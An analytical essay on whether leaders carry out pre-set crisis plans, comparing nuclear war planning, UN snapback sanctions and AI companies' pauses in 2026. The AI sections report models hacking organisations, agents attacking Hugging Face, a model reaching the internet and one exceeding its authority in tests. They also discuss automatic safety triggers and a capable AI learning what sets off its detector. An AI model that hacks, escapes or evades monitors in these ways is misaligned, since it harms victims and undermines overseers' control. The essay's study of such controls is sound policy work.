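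On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

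OpenAI therefore carried out its commitment in altered form. It did more than many of the leaders described earlier in that it acted while still unsure that the trigger had occurred. However, acting on a false alarm would only have delayed its work, whereas those leaders could have started a war. OpenAI also did less than they did in another respect, because it stopped only some of the work on Astra and released the model within a month of the first warning.

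This kept the promise only if the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI decides that itself. A company can satisfy such a rule by improving its safeguards or by setting an easier standard for them. Outsiders can't easily rule out the second, especially since Axios reported in August that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. Rewriting them was reasonable after such a failure, but it meant the plan was changing in the same weeks that the company had to apply it.

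### Anthropic drops a pledge and then delays anyway

Anthropic had made a broader promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which from 2023 committed it to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and removed that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

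The company reasoned that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would be left to build the most advanced AI. Amodei made a related argument in an essay on 30 November, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he expects the technology to bring great benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

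Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the February change the end of voluntary pauses. Critics have reason to object, because the leading developers are usually within months of one another, so a promise to pause only with a significant lead might never apply. The promise also has a form of Schelling's credibility problem, since a company faces the strongest pressure to continue when a rival is close behind, which is when outsiders most need the promise to hold.

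Still, Anthropic might not have kept the old pledge the first time it was tested. If its managers knew in February that they would not stop alone, keeping the promise would have been misleading, much like the disaster plans that companies write to reassure regulators. Removing it made the company's policy weaker but probably more honest. The removal also showed that a company can drop an if-then commitment without the trigger ever occurring, a case that the five outcomes used here do not cover. "Overtaken" comes closest, but the company, rather than events, ended the plan.

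Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. In the same essay Amodei announced that it had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that he described the setbacks as "costly delays".

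Some of the effects are measurable. Anthropic says it has repaired more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and UA.News reports that more than 100 other employees are following them. But Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei admits will recover some of the lost time. The company had raised about $81 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before his essay, so it could afford a delay. It also had a new reason to look trustworthy, though investors wanted new models too.

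Amodei also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests roughly how much he thinks competition allows one company to do alone.

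### Commitments kept and measures improvised

| Event in 2026 | Prior written plan | Trigger | Action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models hack three organisations | None known for a pause | Breaches from April onwards | Disclosure on 30 July; a pause in some riskier training, announced on 31 August | Over three months to disclosure |
| Gemini hacks three companies | None known for a pause | Breaches in May | Disclosure on 18 September | About four months |
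| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | None known for a pause | Attack of 11–13 July, traced on 20 July | Two-week pause in some training; largest run held until 28 August | Announced 29 days after tracing |
| GPT-6 Astra approaches the Critical level | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI could not rule it out on 7 August | Partial pause, then a restricted release | None for the pause; 25 days to confirm the level |
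| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | None known for a pause | Incident of 20 September | Broad pause until 1 October | About a day at most |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authority in tests | No public threshold known for this behaviour | Internal tests | OpenAI shelved the October release | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays its next model | A pledge to pause, removed in February | None | Pre-training postponed from November to January or later | Not applicable |

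Only the Astra case clearly had a published threshold with a measure attached, and OpenAI carried out that measure in altered form. As far as the public record shows, the other pauses were improvised. Companies may have unpublished internal procedures, and a same-day stop in September suggests that OpenAI had some routine for such stops by then. Even so, these responses were much less orderly than if-then commitments seem to promise.

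The mismatch with the written thresholds resembles the one in 2020. Developers' commitments mostly concerned what a model would be able to do, as measured before its release, but most of the trouble in 2026 came from what models did during training and testing, before any release. Astra's hacking ability was the exception, and it was the one case that a written rule covered well.

Improvisation worked better for the AI companies than it had for the British government. One reason is that pausing training was less disruptive than a lockdown, which shuts schools and leaves people without work. The completed pauses lasted two weeks or less, and a company can restart training when it likes. Another reason is that the same managers could see the problem, decide and give the order, without needing four governments or several agencies to agree. Neither advantage would last in a worse emergency, in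 which a company might have to withdraw a system that hospitals or banks relied on, or persuade its competitors to stop as well.

OpenAI also began responding faster, taking weeks in the summer but about a day in September. Practice and embarrassment probably contributed as much as planning. Public pressure was rising too, and by the end of November OpenAI's leaders were proposing shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems should become. A company without a recent scandal might not react as quickly.

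Amodei has made a new if-then commitment. He has promised to extend the delay if Anthropic's progress on safety and security does not satisfy him by January 2027. He has not published a measure of sufficient progress, so he could end or extend the delay without breaking the promise.

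## What makes a plan more likely to be carried out, and at what risk?

Amodei's promise to extend Anthropic's delay leaves him to judge whether the company has made enough progress. Most leaders keep that kind of freedom, but planners have four main ways to make action more likely. They can offer the leader a smaller step, involve the leader in the planning, give subordinates authority in advance, or arrange for the action to go ahead unless somebody stops it. Each also makes some kinds of mistake more likely.

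### Smaller steps

A leader who would refuse a huge operation may order a small one, especially one they can call off later. Kennedy blockaded Cuba instead of bombing it, and Trump cancelled air strikes on Iran in 2019 but let a cyberattack go ahead. The French ministers of 1936 might have acted if their generals had offered them anything smaller than mobilizing 750,000 men.

America's first comprehensive plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), had no option for a small attack, and the historian David Rosenberg later called it "an American Schlieffen Plan". *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes the plan, which took effect in April 1961. If the president ordered the full attack before an expected Soviet strike, American forces would send more than 3,200 nuclear weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. If the Soviets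 struck first, the forces on high alert would send 1,706 weapons against 725 targets. The planners' standards of damage required three 80-kiloton weapons for a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had bombed with a single 22-kiloton weapon. The head of the Marine Corps objected that the plan treated all the communist countries alike, even any that had stayed out of the war.

The plan appalled Defense Secretary McNamara, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007), but the first version revised under him was still massively destructive. It let the president spare particular countries or attack only military targets, but one insider called the result "five choices for massive retaliation". Presidents Nixon and Carter asked for limited options in directives they signed in 1974 and 1980. Burr dates the first fundamental change in the attack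 options to the late 1970s, more than fifteen years after Kennedy's officials began pressing for one.

No president has had to decide whether to use any version of the SIOP, so this history can't show that smaller options make an order more likely. It does show how long a reform can take when the planners don't want it. The main objection to limited nuclear options was that they might make an order more likely, as intended. A president might think a small strike safe enough to order, and the other side might respond with an all-out attack.

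Small steps are also not always reversible. Using a single nuclear weapon would be a tiny step compared with carrying out the SIOP, but it could not be undone. The blockade of Cuba involved a large part of the US Navy, yet Kennedy could have lifted it within hours.

### Leaders who know the plan

*Planning for the Unthinkable* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) explains that leaders usually set general guidance for nuclear war and leave officers to turn it into strike plans. If leaders were more involved in the planning, they might trust the plan more in a crisis, or at least find out early that they would never use it.

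The American record supports the second possibility better than the first. In November 1958 Eisenhower heard a briefing on an imagined war in which the United States dropped a weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. He thought there was a limit to the devastation people could endure, and he later ordered a study of alternatives. That study led to the SIOP, which he said frightened the devil out of him. He still supported its approval in late 1960, and it took effect about ten weeks after he left office.

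Kennedy therefore inherited a plan he had not shaped. He heard a briefing on nuclear war in July 1961 and, perhaps afterwards, remarked to Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race" (National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*). By September, during the Berlin crisis, he was asking whether he could spare cities or China, and what would happen if the warning turned out to be false. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) adds that Kennedy and his aides briefly considered a limited first strike. In 1968 President Johnson shut down American officers' planning for the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The preparations had gone ahead without his full knowledge, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

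In these cases, leaders who learned about a plan tried to shrink or stop it. There is no good evidence that rehearsing a plan makes a leader more likely to carry it out. McGeorge Bundy played in a game in which bombing North Vietnam failed, and recommended bombing it five months later. A proper comparison would be difficult because leaders who ask for briefings probably differ from those who don't.

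The more modest benefit of involving leaders in planning is that they can object to a plan they dislike while the staff still have time to write another. Involvement takes hours of a leader's time and must be repeated after every election. It can also make a leader too attached to a plan, as Donald Rumsfeld's revisions of the Iraq plan suggest.

### Authority given in advance

Pre-delegation is meant for when nobody can reach the leader in time. In the mid-1950s Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of American territory. In late 1959 he approved much broader instructions, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). These let a few top commanders, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe, respond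 to certain attacks with nuclear weapons if they could not contact the president.

*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr 2001) shows how closely Eisenhower supervised the drafting of the instructions. He objected that giving a local commander authority to use nuclear weapons "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The instructions limited the authority to listed types of attack, such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad, to exclude border skirmishes. The authority lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president or a successor.

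Even this careful text did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. So if the Warsaw Pact had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own authority. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons early in such a war anyway, which may be why Eisenhower accepted the risk.

Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, reports that the instructions in force under Johnson, codenamed Furtherance, called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. Johnson had approved updated instructions in March 1964, believing they were basically the same as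 Eisenhower's. His advisers recommended changing them in October 1968. Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, said, "This was dangerous," and Johnson approved the new version the next day.

No commander ever used this advance authority, but that is weak evidence that it was safe, because the conditions for using it never arose. A bad instruction did stay in force for years, although officials could have changed it at any time, and secrecy probably helped it last. Even people writing top-secret studies of how a war might cut off communications could not discuss the advance authority. Secrecy also wasted much of the authority's value as a deterrent, because Soviet leaders could only guess that killing the president would not prevent retaliation.

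### Sanctions that return unless someone stops them

An automatic trigger goes further than pre-delegation, because nobody has to give the final order. The United Nations used one against Iran in September 2025. The Security Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran as part of the 2015 nuclear agreement, with a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring them. UN News (2025) sets out the steps:

1. A participant in the agreement notifies the Council that another has seriously breached it.
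2. Within 30 days the Council votes on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, the old sanctions return.

The Council normally needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member to impose sanctions, so Russia or China could have blocked them. Under snapback, it needed the same nine votes and no veto to continue sanctions relief. Britain, France or the United States could therefore veto the relief, and the sanctions would have returned even if every member had abstained.

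France, Germany and Britain gave notice at the end of August. On 19 September the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same count. The sanctions were due to return on the evening of 27 September, even though the Council had passed no new resolution imposing them.

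The plan was carried out as written, but people still had to decide to start it. Snapback moved that decision from the whole Council to any one participant. By France's account, Iran had stopped keeping its commitments in 2019, but the three governments did not trigger snapback until six years later, a few weeks before the procedure was due to expire. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

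The snapback also could not make anyone comply with the restored sanctions. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* quotes the Russian delegate: "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Iran's foreign minister called any revival of the sanctions null and void. British and American diplomats stressed that negotiations could still lead to the sanctions being removed. That would take a new resolution, which either government could veto. The return of the sanctions did not settle the dispute either, since the United States and Israel attacked Iran again five months later.

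### How often would an alarm be right?

The Council could at least argue about the evidence before the sanctions returned. A trigger connected directly to a detector would act on every alarm, and when the feared event is rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is good.

Suppose the event is real in one of every 1,000 periods. The detector catches 95 percent of real events and gives a false alarm in 2 percent of the other periods. Over 100,000 periods the results would be:

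| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event is real | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No event | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5 percent, are correct. Responding to every alarm breaks even only if the gain from responding to a real event is about 21 times the loss from responding to a false alarm.

An alarm is more likely to be correct if a second detector must confirm it, or if the crisis is severe enough to make a real event more likely. If the second detector is as good as the first and their errors are independent, about 69 percent of alarms are correct, but the pair misses nearly 10 percent of real events, compared with 5 percent for one detector. In a crisis so severe that the event occurs in one of every 20 periods, a single detector's alarms are correct about 71 percent of the time.

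Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, used both kinds of information on the night of 26 September 1983. He was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the computer indicated a missile launch from the United States, and then several more. RFE/RL puts the number at five. The crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but neither the satellite's visual picture nor the ground radars confirmed a launch. Petrov thought the United States would not attack without warning and would not use so few missiles if it did. He also knew the system was new and had given false alarms before. He reported that the alarm was false. The software had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

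Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks this exaggerates the danger. The alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, where officers would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov's report. At most, they and the political leaders would probably have issued a preliminary command, which would have made it possible to transmit a launch order later. After that, Soviet procedure required them to wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

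If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union's best protection was a plan that allowed its leaders to wait. They could wait because they expected enough of their missiles to survive a first strike. One Soviet document assumed only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the 1980s, Soviet officials also discussed a system that would order retaliation automatically if an attack killed the leadership. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way.

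Podvig describes another incident in which human judgement worked. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the others recognised the order as a mistake. This was reassuring, but it also suggests that operators who are used to faulty signals may disregard a genuine one.

### Is discretion the problem?

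People who favour binding rules can use much of this history to support their case. A leader who acts has to answer for the damage at once, while the harm from waiting comes later and is easier to blame on someone else. The evidence is never complete, so there is always a respectable reason to wait another week. British ministers lost most of February 2020 this way, and the European governments put off snapback until it was about to expire. On this view, plans fail because leaders are free to set them aside, and better options or more briefings will not help much.

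The argument is strongest when a danger grows steadily and an early response would require little sacrifice, and much weaker when the response could start a war. In 1964 an automatic trigger could have sent American forces to attack a Chinese reactor that did not exist. In 1914 the problem was that the Kaiser had too little freedom to change his army's plan.

A plan can also let leaders keep a veto but require them to use it openly. For example, it might take effect after 48 hours unless the leader signs an order stopping it and gives a reason. Leaders could still refuse, but not by doing nothing. Because leaders sometimes miss deadlines through confusion or illness, a plan could take effect by accident, so this rule would suit a public health measure better than an air strike.

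### Which parts of an AI plan could be automatic?

False alarms would have very different consequences under the two kinds of AI plan. If each period is a day, the detector would give about seven false alarms a year, and a real event would occur roughly every three years. If a developer stopped a training run for a day after every alarm, it would lose about a week a year to false alarms, less than OpenAI lost in its September pause alone. A government that bombed a rival's data centres after every alarm would launch about seven mistaken attacks in the first year.

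| | Dangerous AI incident | Rival's AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Could be automatic | Cutting an agent's network access, pausing a run, saving records, telling the victim | Calling officials together, tightening security at home, asking the rival for an explanation |
| Could be pre-delegated | Keeping a run stopped, isolating one data centre for a few days | Blocking an intrusion into one's own networks |
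| Should await a leader | Withdrawing a system that hospitals or banks rely on, shutting down networks across a country | Sabotage, cyberattacks on the rival, bombing |

Pre-delegation would let the engineer on duty during an incident stop a run without asking the executive whose product would be delayed. Eisenhower's instructions are a reasonable model. They listed the conditions for acting, and the delegated authority ended once someone senior took over. The experience with Furtherance suggests that an outsider should reread the rules regularly. Another rule, based on snapback, would keep a paused model paused unless a named panel votes to restart it. The panel would need members from outside the company, since the company's managers have the most to gain from restarting.

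Even automatic measures that cause little disruption can become less effective over time. Engineers who see about twenty false alarms for every real one may raise the threshold until the alarm stops bothering them, and a capable AI system might learn what sets it off. The disruption also has to stay small. Pausing a training run delays the developer, but suspending a model that thousands of businesses use could do more harm than the fault that set off the alarm.

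A more basic problem with a plan against a rival is that nobody knows how accurate the detector is. Officers who ran nuclear warning systems learned from years of false alarms. But no intelligence agency has ever had to recognise a foreign AGI project that was about to succeed, so none could honestly claim a 95 percent detection rate or any other. The rival could also hide a real project, or make a harmless one look alarming to discourage competitors.

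Supporters of MAIM might object that a threat will not deter anyone if it depends on a hesitant president. Automatic sabotage would be more credible, but it could hit a harmless project and give the rival good reason to retaliate. Smaller options are less dangerous if a president decides when to use them. Before announcing any such threat, the president should probably test it in a game against a team that can retaliate, which the players in RAND's games never faced.
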